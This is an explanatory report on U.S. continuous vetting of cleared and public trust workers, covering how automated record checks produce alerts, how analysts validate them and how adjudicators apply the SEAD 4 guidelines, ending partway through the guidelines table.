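# Human Review of Automated Alerts in Security Clearance Vetting

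## What is continuous vetting, and who runs it?

Continuous vetting is the United States government's ongoing, automated checking of records on people it has already investigated and decided to trust. Software compares the identifying details of enrolled workers with criminal, financial, terrorism, foreign travel and other records. A record that meets a written condition, called a threshold, produces an alert. People then work out whether the alert concerns the right person and whether it matters, and in serious cases officials decide whether the worker keeps a security clearance. The checks cover several million service members, civil servants and contractor employees. They replaced reinvestigations of cleared workers every five or ten years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, stopped offering those reinvestigations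 in June 2026.

### Clearances and public trust positions

A security clearance is a formal decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) lists three levels, ranked by the harm disclosure could do to national security: "damage" for confidential material, "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. To see particular material, the holder must also have a "need to know" it and sign a nondisclosure agreement. A federal agency must sponsor the applicant, even for a job with a private contractor. An investigator then gathers the facts, and an adjudicator who took no part in the investigation makes the decision.

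Many more people are eligible than have access. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy, reported in its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) that 4,243,937 people were eligible on October 1, 2019, and 2,949,756 of them had access. Lindy Kyzer of ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, used later government data to estimate that roughly 5.5 million people were eligible in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, and 2.2 to 2.4 million of them had access. The two counts may have used different methods. Kyzer offers a plausible reason for the gap between eligibility and access, which is that people who leave the military or a cleared job keep their eligibility for a time.

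A large part of the federal workforce goes through vetting without needing a clearance. According to the government's fact sheet *Personnel Vetting Basics*, agencies rate each position on its risk to the public's trust in government and its sensitivity for national security. A job can be moderate or high risk but have no bearing on national security. Officials call such jobs "non-sensitive public trust" positions, and they can include jobs with control over public money. The decision about whether to trust someone to do the work is called a "suitability" or "fitness" decision. Continuous vetting began with clearance holders and reached public trust workers years later, which is why the two groups' enrollment figures differ so much.

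### Why the government gave up periodic reinvestigation

Under the old system, the government reinvestigated workers with secret clearances every ten years and those with top secret clearances every five. Moderate- and high-risk public trust posts also had a five-year cycle, according to *For Administrators*, a National Institutes of Health staff page. Each time, the worker filled in the background questionnaire again, investigators repeated their checks, and an adjudicator reviewed the results. Between investigations, the government relied largely on workers to report their own problems and on supervisors to pass on what they noticed. If a worker was arrested in the second year of a ten-year cycle, the clearing agency might not find out for eight years.

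Two events in 2013 made the gap a political issue. In June, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor with a top secret clearance, gave journalists a large number of classified documents. In September, Aaron Alexis, a contractor's employee with a secret clearance, shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. Police had arrested Alexis since he received his clearance in 2008, but his next reinvestigation was still years away. Automated checks of arrest records can fix almost exactly this kind of failure. Snowden's case fits less well, because he had no publicly known arrest or bad debt that would have produced an alert.

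The other motive was to reduce delays, and official accounts give it at least equal weight. ODNI's overview of the program, *Continuous Evaluation*, cites both "large classified information leaks" and investigation backlogs as reasons for reform, and the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025) says lengthy delays spurred the executive branch to act. Reinvestigations occupied investigators who could have worked on new applicants. In *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*, Overbaugh (2026), then DCSA's acting director, told a House committee that the backlog peaked at 725,000 pending cases in April 2018. Replacing periodic reinvestigations was expected to shorten that queue and reveal problems sooner.

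How much sooner continuous vetting finds problems is harder to establish. In the Department of Defense's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*, Heather Green, then a senior DCSA vetting official, described an alert the agency received on July 31, 2021 about a warrant for attempted murder, arising from an incident the day before. Staff validated the alert and told the person's security manager and the police, who made an arrest. The next reinvestigation would have come five and a half years later. Agencies tend to choose striking cases to promote new programs, so the averages matter more. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problem behavior three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. If problems arise at random and reinvestigations happen on time, the average wait should be half the cycle, or two and a half years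 for a five-year cycle and five years for a ten-year one. Late reinvestigations could explain why DCSA's figures are higher, but the government gives no method with its estimates.

### From continuous evaluation to continuous vetting

The idea predates the events of 2013. *Executive Order 13467*, which President George W. Bush signed in June 2008, defined "continuous evaluation". The term meant reviewing the background of someone eligible for classified information at any time during that eligibility, including new checks of government and commercial databases, according to ClearanceJobs' *What's the Difference Between Continuous Evaluation and Continuous Vetting* (2020). The order also created the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that still leads vetting reform.

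Executive Order 13764, an amending order of January 2017, added the term "continuous vetting" and extended ongoing checks to people without a clearance. Continuous vetting applies to any "covered individual", a category that includes nearly everyone who works for or on behalf of the executive branch. It assesses whether the person still meets the "applicable requirements" for their position.

ODNI made continuous evaluation, the older and narrower idea, mandatory on January 12, 2018 through Security Executive Agent Directive 6 (SEAD 6). The directive set common policy, including a rule that agencies verify what the checks return before acting against anyone. At that stage, officials presented the checks as an addition to reinvestigation. An archived version of the Department of Commerce's *Continuous Evaluation* page describes a process that "supplements and enhances, but does not replace"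 existing procedures. The department has since removed the wording about not replacing them.

In March 2018 the council's leaders began Trusted Workforce 2.0, a series of reforms intended to give the government a single vetting system, reduce five levels of investigation to three and replace periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting. By the autumn of 2021 DCSA had enrolled everyone in the Defense Department with a clearance, about 3.6 million service members, civilians and contractors, in the first stage of continuous vetting, which was limited mainly to criminal and terrorism records. The next stage, called 1.5, would add suspicious financial activity and foreign travel, and the department expected it to make reinvestigations unnecessary.

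The old reinvestigation product remained available for almost five more years. Delays to the new IT system slowed the wider reform, and some agencies kept ordering reinvestigations they no longer needed. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 shows that the number of reinvestigations agencies scheduled fell from 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026. DCSA withdrew the product at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, but is still completing the reinvestigations already ordered.

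Continuous vetting keeps one part of the old routine, the periodic questionnaire. DCSA (2026) announced in May that contractor employees in national security positions must submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of eligibility. For someone with a secret clearance, that is twice as often as under the ten-year cycle.

### Who does what

Several agencies share responsibility for the process. Two offices set policy, each for a different part of the workforce. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for people in national security positions, including everyone with a clearance. It also checks on other agencies. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reports that ODNI teams assess about 30 agencies or their components each year and that every vetting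 agency must send in data quarterly. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, sets the rules for everyone else, including public trust workers. Both offices sit on the Performance Accountability Council with a senior defense official and the Office of Management and Budget, which chairs it.

OPM used to conduct most background investigations too. The White House's *Transferring Responsibility for Background Investigations to the Department of Defense* (2019) moved that work to the Department of Defense, where DCSA took it over. DCSA now performs about 95 percent of federal background investigations. It also makes 85 percent of national security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025), because it adjudicates for the Department of Defense and for cleared industry. In September 2025, President Trump signed an order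 giving the department the additional title "Department of War", which officials have since used in testimony and progress reports.

The employing agency decides how much vetting a position needs, sponsors the worker and enrolls them in the automated checks. Outside the Defense Department, most agencies also adjudicate their own employees' cases, so the organization that needs the work done often makes the final decision about a clearance.

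A contractor's facility security officer is a company employee who submits the five-year questionnaires and receives cleared employees' reports of arrests, debts and similar matters. DCSA encourages these reports because it would rather learn of an incident from the employee than from an alert. The officer cannot grant or revoke clearances and may not learn much about an alert. In a survey for GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), an estimated 35 percent of contractors reported difficulty getting information about continuous vetting alerts. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported that LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor Mantech, had asked DCSA to involve these officers in resolving alerts. Coleman said unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions.

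Two systems do most of the automated checking. DCSA's system, Mirador, serves the Defense Department and other agencies. ODNI's is the Continuous Evaluation System, which keeps the older term in its name. An agency may subscribe to either or build its own. The Department of Energy combines its own systems with DCSA's service.

Who reviews an alert first depends on the system. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, DCSA receives the alert and assesses whether it is valid and worth investigating. ODNI's software queries the databases, applies its rules and sends an alert to the subscribing agency, according to the system's legal notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2021). The agency's security officials then verify that the record belongs to the enrolled person and decide whether to investigate further. ODNI keeps the returned records only as long as it needs to deliver them.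 The quality of the first human check therefore depends on DCSA's staff in DCSA's system and on dozens of separate security offices in ODNI's.

### How many people the checks cover

The council publishes two enrollment rates each quarter.

| Quarter | Whole workforce | Non-sensitive public trust |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 70% | 6% |
| April–June 2025 | 70% | 10% |
| July–September 2025 | 72% | 27% |
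| October–December 2025 | 74% | 34% |
| January–March 2026 | 74% | 35% |
| April–June 2026 | 78% | 54% |

The last row covers the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The 54 percent is a share of all workers in non-sensitive public trust positions, based on agencies' own counts. The council has asked agencies for new counts after the recent cuts to the federal workforce and expects the total to fall, so any further rise in this rate may come partly from a smaller total.

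The Performance Accountability Council does not define what the 78 percent is a share of. In an earlier issue of the same report, from the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the council describes its aim as enrolling "the entire vetted workforce", which is the most likely denominator. That would include people in low-risk jobs, whose enrollment has not begun. The chart behind the figure has a scale from 4.4 to 5 million. If that scale counts enrolled people, the whole vetted workforce is roughly 5.6 to 6.4 million. Even 5 million enrolled people would be fewer than the 5.5 million whom Kyzer counts as eligible for a clearance, and the enrolled total also includes public trust workers. Many people who hold eligibility but no cleared job are therefore probably outside the checks, although the council reports that it has already enrolled the national security workforce.

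Tom Giancoli, a DCSA branch chief, said in September 2026 that about 948,000 contractor employees were in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, Jamison reported. That implies a total near 3.8 million, well below the total in the council's chart. Giancoli may have been counting only people enrolled in DCSA's own service.

The council had planned to finish enrolling public trust workers by September 2025 and now expects to be mostly done by the end of 2026. It plans to open continuous vetting to low-risk positions by September 2027 and to cover the full population a year later.

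## How does a record become an alert?

Software has to find records, match them to the right worker and test them against the thresholds before an alert reaches an analyst. The analyst's validation is the first human check.

### Enrollment

The employing agency or company asks DCSA to enroll a worker, and DCSA signs the worker up for the required checks. The searches depend on the details supplied at this point. According to ODNI's privacy notice of June 2024, its system holds each person's name, other names used, date and place of birth, Social Security number, gender, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and passport information. Clearance holders agree to the monitoring when they apply. CHCOC's *Continuous Vetting for Non-Sensitive Public Trust Positions* (2023), guidance for federal personnel chiefs, requires public trust workers to have a questionnaire on file, completed within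 the past five years, before their agency can enroll them.

Out-of-date details weaken every later step. If a worker marries and changes her name, a search under her old name may miss a new court judgment. Ryan Dennis, then the DCSA official in charge of continuous vetting, gave this risk as the reason for keeping the five-year questionnaire. Jones's *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, a June 2023 article on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, summarizes an interview with him and is one of the fullest public accounts of how DCSA's system works.

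Enrollment can also end. In April 2026 DCSA added an "unenrolled" status to its clearance database for people who lose their affiliation with a sponsoring security office, according to DCSA's *Industry DISS Automated Provisioning Initiative*.

### What the systems check, and when

Dennis described three kinds of check. In a subscription check, the owner of a database sends a notice whenever new information appears about an enrolled person. In a time-based check, the software repeats its query on a schedule. An event-driven check follows a change in the worker's life, a report to the agency, or a similar event.

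GAO's *Personnel Vetting*, a December 2021 audit, lists the seven categories of data in which the government requires checks for people in national security positions. The right-hand column shows what officials have said publicly about timing.

| Category | What a check can find | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal activity | Arrests, warrants, charges, convictions | Subscription for people in the FBI's Rap Back service; otherwise not public |
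| Terrorism | Entries in government terrorism databases | Not public |
| Credit | Overdue debts | Once a year |
| Suspicious financial activity | Transactions that may point to fraud or other crime | Not public |
| Foreign travel | Trips abroad | Not public |
| Public records | Court judgments, liens, bankruptcies | Not public |
| Eligibility | Clearance status and earlier decisions | Not public |

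Dennis also counted seven categories, but his list included "employment conduct" and "interpersonal engagements". He seems to have listed the kinds of behavior that concern DCSA, while GAO listed kinds of data.

GAO reported that the systems ran their checks daily or monthly, depending on the database. A 2015 law sets a much lower minimum for cleared people, two automated checks every five years. *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting* (2020), a joint memo from ODNI and the Office of Personnel Management, sets a minimum frequency for each category, but ODNI blacked out those frequencies when it released the memo. A worker therefore cannot learn from public sources whether a new tax lien would reach the system within a day, a month or longer.

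GAO found that the two main systems, DCSA's Mirador and ODNI's Continuous Evaluation System, do not search the same databases, even within the same category. The same event could therefore produce an alert in one system but not the other.

Agencies also add their own information. The 2020 memo directs them to include security violations, misconduct investigations, insider threat information, reports from the worker or others, and user activity monitoring, which tracks what someone does on government computers. These sources can raise a concern when no outside database holds a relevant record.

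### Matching a record to a person

In most of these searches, the software checks the name, birth date, Social Security number and other biographical details that the agency supplied against those in the outside record. The Social Security number is the most useful because in principle it belongs to only one person. Many records, especially those from criminal courts, lack one, so the software must rely on less distinctive details.

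A name and birth date may not be enough to identify one person. Suppose that 30,000 American adults share a first and last name, and that their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. On average, more than one of them was born on each day. A middle name or an address would separate most of these people, but some records have neither.

A loose matching rule, such as one that accepts similar spellings, can attach strangers' records to enrolled workers, while a strict rule can miss workers' own records when a clerk has mistyped a digit or a name has changed. Neither DCSA nor ODNI has published the combination of details that its software accepts as a match. Reviewers must sort out the mistaken matches that a loose rule produces. Central Intelligence Agency officials told GAO that they were spending significant effort confirming whether alerts were relevant to their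 personnel.

Fingerprints avoid most of this difficulty because they don't change with marriage or a move, and people who share a name have different prints. The reference publisher Salem Press reports that new algorithms raised the accuracy of the FBI's ten-finger matching from 92.6 to 99.6 percent. The improvement reduced the need for manual review of prints by 90 percent, though a single accuracy figure does not separate false matches from missed ones. A fingerprint match shows that the police took this person's prints, but not whether the charge was justified or whether the court later dropped it.

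### Rap Back

Rap Back (Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back) is the FBI service that applies fingerprint matching to continuous vetting. Before the FBI introduced it in 2014, a national criminal history check showed a person's record only on the day of the search. In October 2018, the service became available to federal agencies for checking clearance holders.

William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator, described the process in an account published by ClearanceJobs. When police arrest and book someone, they take fingerprints and send them with the booking information to a state repository and the FBI. The FBI compares the prints with those it already holds. If they match those of an enrolled person, the FBI automatically sends a notice to the agency that enrolled them. If DCSA enrolled the person, its staff then check whether the government already knew about the arrest.

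DCSA describes the notices as "real-time". In a case that Henderson traced, police arrested a clearance holder on January 8, 2021, and DCSA opened an incident report nineteen days later. That interval includes work by DCSA's own staff, so the FBI's notice may have arrived much sooner.

Rap Back can report more than arrests. ClearanceJobsBlog's *Continuous Vetting Rap Back Program Update* (2024), citing DCSA figures for the first part of that year, reports that more than 602,000 people were enrolled and that the service had produced 2,232 alerts, or about one for every 270 people. Arrests accounted for 1,258 of the alerts, or 56 percent. Others concerned active warrants and court updates on earlier charges, and one arose from the fingerprints of a dead person at a crime scene. New fingerprints can also prompt a notice. According to an FBI privacy assessment quoted by the civil liberties group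 CDT (2016), the bureau's system checks all incoming prints, civil and criminal, against the civil prints it has kept. ClearanceJobs' *Rap Back Notification in DISS and Your Clearance* (2026) accordingly reassured a reader with no recent legal trouble that a Rap Back entry in his clearance record did not mean that anyone had reported an arrest.

Subscribing agencies can choose which events prompt a notice, according to The Intercept's *The FBI Is Building a National Watchlist That Gives Companies Real-Time Updates* (2017). The FBI can return much more than a record of that event. The Department of Energy's *Federal Bureau of Investigations Next Generation Information Rap Back Questions and Answers* (2024) tells employees that the bureau provides a person's entire criminal history, with no time limit. A new arrest can therefore bring a twenty-year-old arrest back to the agency's attention.

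The service has two large gaps. It depends on the police taking fingerprints and sending them to the FBI, so an offense that ends with a ticket and no booking may never appear. It also covers only enrolled people, and much of the contractor workforce is not yet enrolled. DCSA (2026) announced in February that it would enroll contractor employees in three phases. The first began in April with people whose fingerprints DCSA has held since May 2018. The second will use prints in the FBI's files since June 2010. The third, which has no date yet, covers people with no prints on file, who will have to submit them. SAIC (2026), a large defense contractor, aims to finish enrolling its cleared staff by the end of 2027. Until people are enrolled, criminal checks on them depend on names and other biographical details.

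An agency can overlook a gap in enrollment because it receives no notices about a person who is not enrolled, just as it receives none about an enrolled person with no arrests. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services (2026) found that some state agencies thought they were subscribed to Rap Back when they were not.

### Thresholds

After the software links a record to a worker, it applies the thresholds, which officials also call "business rules". Without them, every late credit card payment and parking fine would go to an analyst. Dennis said a "very low percentage" of clearance holders ever generate an alert.

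Dennis disclosed two of DCSA's rules. Under the first, the system produces an alert when a person has more than $20,000 in debts that have gone unpaid for more than 120 days. He called this one of the most common causes of alerts. The second covers misdemeanor arrests, warrants, charges and convictions within the past five years. The time limit matters because sources such as Rap Back return old offenses along with new ones.

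No complete list of thresholds is public. The 2020 memo changed the thresholds for flagging financial delinquencies and traffic violations, according to ClearanceJobsBlog, but ODNI blacked out large parts of the released copy. ODNI cited two Freedom of Information Act exemptions, one for material that another law protects and one for law enforcement techniques. Some secrecy is reasonable, because people could stay just below the debt limit if they knew it, or pay off a loan before a check if they knew the date. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether a rule is sensible, and workers from telling whether the system has applied it correctly. The two rules that Dennis described may have changed since 2023.

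### What happens when a threshold moves

A debt rule shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The following table gives illustrative numbers for one million enrolled workers, of whom 1,000 have money troubles serious enough to make them a security risk. Each worker whose overdue debts exceed the threshold produces one alert.

| Threshold | Alerts | Serious cases found | Alerts per serious case |
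|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 30,000 | 950 | 32 |
| $10,000 | 18,000 | 900 | 20 |
| $20,000 | 8,000 | 700 | 11 |
| $40,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 8 |

Cutting the threshold from $20,000 to $10,000 more than doubles the alerts. It finds 200 more serious cases but produces 10,000 more alerts, so analysts must review 50 more alerts for each additional case. The $10,000 rule's overall average of 20 alerts per case understates this extra work. Raising the threshold to $40,000 instead gives analysts 5,000 fewer alerts, but the system misses another 300 people it should have found.

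The pattern holds whenever small debts are much more common than large ones and serious trouble is more common among people with large debts. No threshold in the table finds every serious case without also flagging thousands of workers who pose no risk. When officials write the rule, before any analyst sees an alert, they have to choose between missing more serious cases and flagging more workers who pose no risk.

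Other parts of the rule also affect who is flagged. DCSA adds a person's debts together, so three unpaid bills of $8,000 each produce an alert, even though none would on its own. Shortening the period from 120 days to 90 would also flag people who are less far behind on their payments. If the $20,000 threshold stays fixed, the rule becomes stricter over time because inflation reduces the threshold's real value.

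### Matters the government already knows about

Cleared workers report many events themselves, so a database will often return something the government already knows. Dennis said that no alert results when an analyst sees a self-reported matter in the person's file. But in the same interview, he described the analyst checking for known information after the system has generated an alert. In Henderson's account of Rap Back, too, DCSA staff, not software, decide whether an arrest is new.

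The Performance Accountability Council divides its quarterly count of alerts into those "not previously known" and those that the worker or someone else had already reported. The count therefore includes alerts about known matters, and people remove at least some of these alerts afterward. The software may filter out other known matters before they produce alerts, but no public figure shows how many.

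A system must keep some information about earlier results to recognize a record it has already reported. ODNI's 2024 notice allows for this more clearly than the 2021 notice did, by letting ODNI keep returned records for a set period, along with the data "necessary to implement business rules". ODNI does not say whether its software uses that data to prevent repeat alerts.

### Stages 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0

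The government has introduced these checks in stages. An early version, from December 2016, required agencies to run only a credit check and a criminal name check, on just 5 percent of their workers with top secret eligibility. Stage 1.5 came next, in February 2020. Officials then found that many agencies could not meet its requirements, so in January 2021 they added stage 1.25 as an easier step.

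Stage 1.25 covers eligibility, terrorism and criminal activity, which are three of the seven categories. Agencies that reached this stage could postpone reinvestigations. For public trust workers, Stage 1.25 covers only one category, according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*. Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for 'non-sensitive' federal workforce* reported in 2024 that these workers had criminal checks but no financial ones.

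Stage 1.5 adds credit, suspicious financial activity, foreign travel and public records. It also requires the agency's own information, which was optional at 1.25. An agency that meets the standard can stop reinvestigations altogether. In fiscal 2026 DCSA charged agencies outside the Defense Department $3.35 a month for each person at 1.25 and $6.70 at 1.5, and the higher price includes work to resolve the alerts. The national security workforce is now at 1.5, and the council reports that most public trust workers enrolled through DCSA are too. It expects all public trust workers to be at 1.5 or 2.0 by the end of 2027.

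Stage 2.0 is meant to be the final form and to cover the whole vetted workforce. The council expects the national security population to reach it in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, but the date depends on the National Background Investigation Services, DCSA's long-delayed IT system. Officials have been less specific about what new data Stage 2.0 will add. One likely addition is a periodic survey of workers and their supervisors. The government's new investigative standards require the survey, and ODNI added it to its list of sources in 2024. It could reveal problems that databases don't record, such as a sudden change in behavior at work.

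### Social media

Agencies have been allowed to look at social media since May 2016, when the intelligence director issued Security Executive Agent Directive 5 (SEAD 5). *Social Media on the SF-86* (Jones, 2026) describes its terms. Once a person has signed a release, agencies may collect publicly available posts that bear on the guidelines for clearance decisions. They may not demand passwords, require someone to log in to a private account, or "friend" the person to see more. They must make thorough efforts to verify that a post belongs to the person, and they may not act on unverified material alone.

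For people who already hold clearances, the 2015 statute that sets the minimum frequency for checks also directs agencies to include social media among their sources. Defense One (2016) reported that in July 2016 the Defense Intelligence Agency was looking for a supplier of automated reports on clearance holders' public posts. According to FAS's *Social Media in Security Clearance Investigations*, members of Congress pressed for wider use while agencies were checking social media only on a "limited and uneven basis".

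ClearanceJobs' *Social Media Not a Part of DoD's Current Continuous Vetting Program* (2021) reported that DCSA was still running pilots of social media checks and that ODNI wanted more evidence that the checks worked. It was unclear whether they would find enough serious information to justify the time needed to authenticate it. Identity matching is a large part of that difficulty. The clearance questionnaire does not ask for usernames, and a social media account rarely shows a Social Security number or a full birth date. Software would have to guess which accounts belong to which workers, using less identifying information than it has for a court record.

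The case for social media checks grew stronger in 2023, when the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who had posted classified documents online. In Raw Story's *How the government's social media screening fails to flag extremists from within*, former ODNI official Charlie Sowell said that a really good continuous vetting system would have picked up some of what Teixeira was doing. But Teixeira shared the documents in a private chat group, and SEAD 5 allows agencies to check only what the public can see. Automated checks of public posts would therefore have missed the leak, though they might have found other warning signs.

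As of 2026, no public evidence shows that social media posts produce automated alerts. Biometric Update reported in September 2024 that the checks did not use social media but might soon. DCSA's current description of continuous vetting lists criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. Jones found no federal source that explains how any agency now carries out the statute's social media requirement. Some agencies may check social media without announcing it.

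### Fixed rules or statistical scores

Public accounts of both main systems describe alerts that come from fixed rules. Dennis said that DCSA's systems hold a list of thresholds and generate an alert when a result meets one, and ODNI's notices refer to business rules. A statistical system would instead combine many facts about a worker, such as debts, travel and past incidents, into a risk score, and flag people with high scores even if no single fact met a threshold. No public document shows that either system produces alerts this way.

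The evidence does not rule it out. DCSA (2025) refers to a "trust profile" and a "preliminary risk profile" for the people it vets but does not explain how it produces them. In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, a DCSA analytics official, said the agency was trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" that it would then bring to a human. Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026) reported that Nehmer did not specify the systems involved. His remark better fits tools that help reviewers assemble evidence than tools that decide whom to flag. User activity monitoring is another possible exception, since agencies run it themselves and the 2020 memo does not prescribe the methods.

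Fingerprint matching, an earlier step, already uses algorithms that measure similarity to help identify whose record it is. A written rule then determines whether the record is serious enough for an alert. An analyst can check a rule-based alert against a definite condition, such as whether the overdue debts exceed $20,000. A risk score would be harder to check, because the analyst would need to know which facts had raised it and by how much.

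## What does a reviewer do with an alert?

An analyst first checks whether an alert is valid and how serious it is. Many alerts end at this step, and the worker may never hear of them. If an alert needs attention, the worker's security officer receives a report, the worker gets a chance to explain, and investigators look for missing facts. An adjudicator then decides whether the worker should keep eligibility.

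Government policy treats an alert as a lead to follow up. ODNI's *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) tells clearance holders that agencies use adverse information from the checks "for investigative lead purposes only" and take no action without further review. The standards for the final decision are in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints in full. SEAD 4 covers clearances and sensitive positions, while agencies apply suitability or fitness standards to workers in non-sensitive public trust positions.

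### Validation

The fullest public account of validation comes from GAO, which described the Defense Department's pilot of Mirador in November 2017. Analysts called an alert valid only if they believed that it concerned the right person and that the matter was both new to the government and relevant to a clearance decision. A supervisor reviewed every alert after the analyst's initial decision. The pilot had 500,000 people enrolled at the end of 2016. DCSA now checks several million, and no public document shows whether supervisors still review every alert.

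To check whether a record belongs to the worker, an analyst compares the details in it with the worker's own and looks for more if the result is unclear. A court's file may contain a middle name, address or photograph that the database left out. According to ODNI, SEAD 6, the 2018 directive on continuous evaluation, requires agencies to make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to verify that potentially disqualifying information belongs to the worker. That phrase sets a high standard for effort but doesn't specify how certain the agency must be.

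The analyst also confirms that the record meets the threshold. For a debt, this can be as simple as adding up the overdue accounts. An arrest may take longer to check, because a database entry of a few words may not show what the charge was or how the case ended.

A record can pass all three of the Defense Department's tests and still be wrong. If a clerk enters a dismissed charge as a conviction, the record still concerns the right person, is new to the government, and is relevant. GAO reported that in the State Department's own pilot, the team asked whether information was "new, accurate, and relevant", wording that makes accuracy part of the first check. Under the Defense Department's tests, a later reviewer or the worker may have to find the clerk's mistake.

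Agencies must record what they did with each alert. The February 2020 memo from ODNI and the Office of Personnel Management defines four statuses:

- not yet resolved
- closed, no action taken
- closed, exception assigned
- closed, eligibility suspended or revoked

None of the four statuses is reserved for mistaken alerts. Another person's arrest, a court error, a debt the worker had already reported and a real problem the worker has since fixed could all end as "no action taken". An agency that records only these statuses cannot tell how often its alerts are wrong, or in what way.

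Workers can find the records hard to interpret too. The ClearanceJobs reader who was puzzled by a Rap Back entry had already asked DCSA about it and got no useful answer.

### Triage

In the Defense Department's pilot, business rules triaged alerts by severity before analysts reviewed them. After validation, how quickly people act depends on how serious the matter is. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) require agencies to respond immediately to an alert that suggests an imminent and serious threat to the worker, other people or a facility. The released parts of the 2020 memo call only for agencies to evaluate other concerns "in a timely manner".

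Most alerts are not urgent, at least at the Department of Homeland Security. Jamison reported that in one recent quarter, 92 percent of the department's alerts were low-risk, 6 percent were medium-risk and 2 percent were high-risk. The department's definitions of the three levels are not public, so the low-risk group could include mistaken matches as well as minor offenses.

An alert ranked low can still hurt the worker later. During its pilot, the State Department put minor matters such as traffic violations in the worker's file for the next reinvestigation. Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator can treat a pattern of minor offenses as a concern even when no single offense would matter. Now that reinvestigations have ended, someone is most likely to read those notes together when the next alert arrives or when the worker submits the five-year questionnaire.

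DCSA's own example of success is the attempted murder warrant of July 2021. The agency's director, William Lietzau, also cited it, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. The Department of Defense reported that staff validated the alert immediately and that the person was arrested and lost access to classified information. Neither account mentions a request for an explanation or an adjudicator's decision before the person lost access.

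The case shows how quickly the process can move, but it was unusually easy to judge. The charge was plainly serious, the warrant was a day old at most, and the police could confirm whom they wanted. An analyst looking at an overdue loan has much less information.

### Notice and explanation

In the pilot, the analyst sent a report on each valid alert to the worker's security manager. For a contractor employee, the contact is usually the facility security officer. In April, DCSA issued revised guidance on continuous vetting to industry, *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026). It explains when to submit questionnaires, but not how DCSA staff validate or rank alerts, or when they tell the company about one.

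When a person works for more than one agency, the ODNI standards make one the primary agency, which must tell the others about an alert and the results of any investigation. Only the primary agency can change the person's eligibility in response. The others can still cut off access to their own classified information.

The worker then has to explain. According to Jones, clearance holders should describe the circumstances, say what they have done to act responsibly and supply any supporting documents. A full answer at the start speeds up the decision. Officials can also send written questions in a formal letter, which a federal employee must sign. Ignoring these questions is risky because, under SEAD 4, refusing to answer truthfully or failing to cooperate without reasonable cause normally leads to an unfavorable decision.

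DCSA may also request a new background questionnaire after an incident report, the entry its database uses for matters of this kind. According to *Maintaining Personnel Vetting Clearances*, an undated DCSA page for security officers, an officer who receives the request passes it to the employee. If DCSA does not have the questionnaire within 30 days, it withdraws the employee's eligibility under the label "Loss of Jurisdiction", and all access must stop. The label does not mean that the employee did anything wrong.

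A missed message can therefore matter as much as the alert itself. Jamison reported that DCSA has had trouble contacting some of the people its alerts are about. The April guidance gives this as one reason for the five-year questionnaire, since people are easier for investigators to find when their contact details are current.

### Further investigation

An adjudicator who reads an incident report can close it with a new eligibility decision or order a partial investigation to gather missing information, according to DCSA. A federal employee must approve any request for more investigation, because it commits public money. Investigators can then obtain court papers, check financial records or question the worker. The 2020 memo from ODNI allows them to interview people by telephone or video, which may suit a case that depends on one unclear fact.

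The adjudicator can also send inadequate work back to investigators. *HCM.A2-5 Vetting Adjudication*, on the website of the government and industry technology group ACT-IAC, describes a federal process in which adjudicators tell investigators when their work is incomplete or insufficient for a decision.

SEAD 4 also lets an agency end an investigation early if it already has reliable and significant disqualifying information, even though the directive otherwise calls for a judgment of the whole person. Investigators might then never collect evidence in the worker's favor, so the worker has a strong reason to supply it at the start.

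### The adjudicative guidelines

SEAD 4 took effect in June 2017 and applies across the executive branch. It sets out thirteen areas of concern, Guidelines A to M. Each guideline lists conditions that "could raise a security concern and may be disqualifying" and conditions that could mitigate the concern. The table gives one or two examples of each.

| Guideline | What can raise a concern | What can mitigate it |
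|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Supporting espionage or terrorism | Not knowing a group's unlawful aims, and leaving on learning of them |
| B. Foreign influence | A foreign relative through whom others could apply pressure | Contact too casual and rare to create much risk |
| C. Foreign preference | Failing to disclose a foreign passport | Dual citizenship that comes only from parents or birthplace |
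| D. Sexual behavior | Behavior that exposes the person to blackmail | The behavior no longer gives anyone leverage |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on a security form | Correcting the lie promptly, before anyone confronts the person |
| F. Financial considerations | Being unable or unwilling to pay debts | A cause largely beyond the person's control, and a responsible response |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving | Treatment and a clear pattern of changed drinking |
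| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | A positive drug test | Established abstinence |
| I. Psychological conditions | A professional's opinion that a condition may impair judgment | Treatment that controls the condition |
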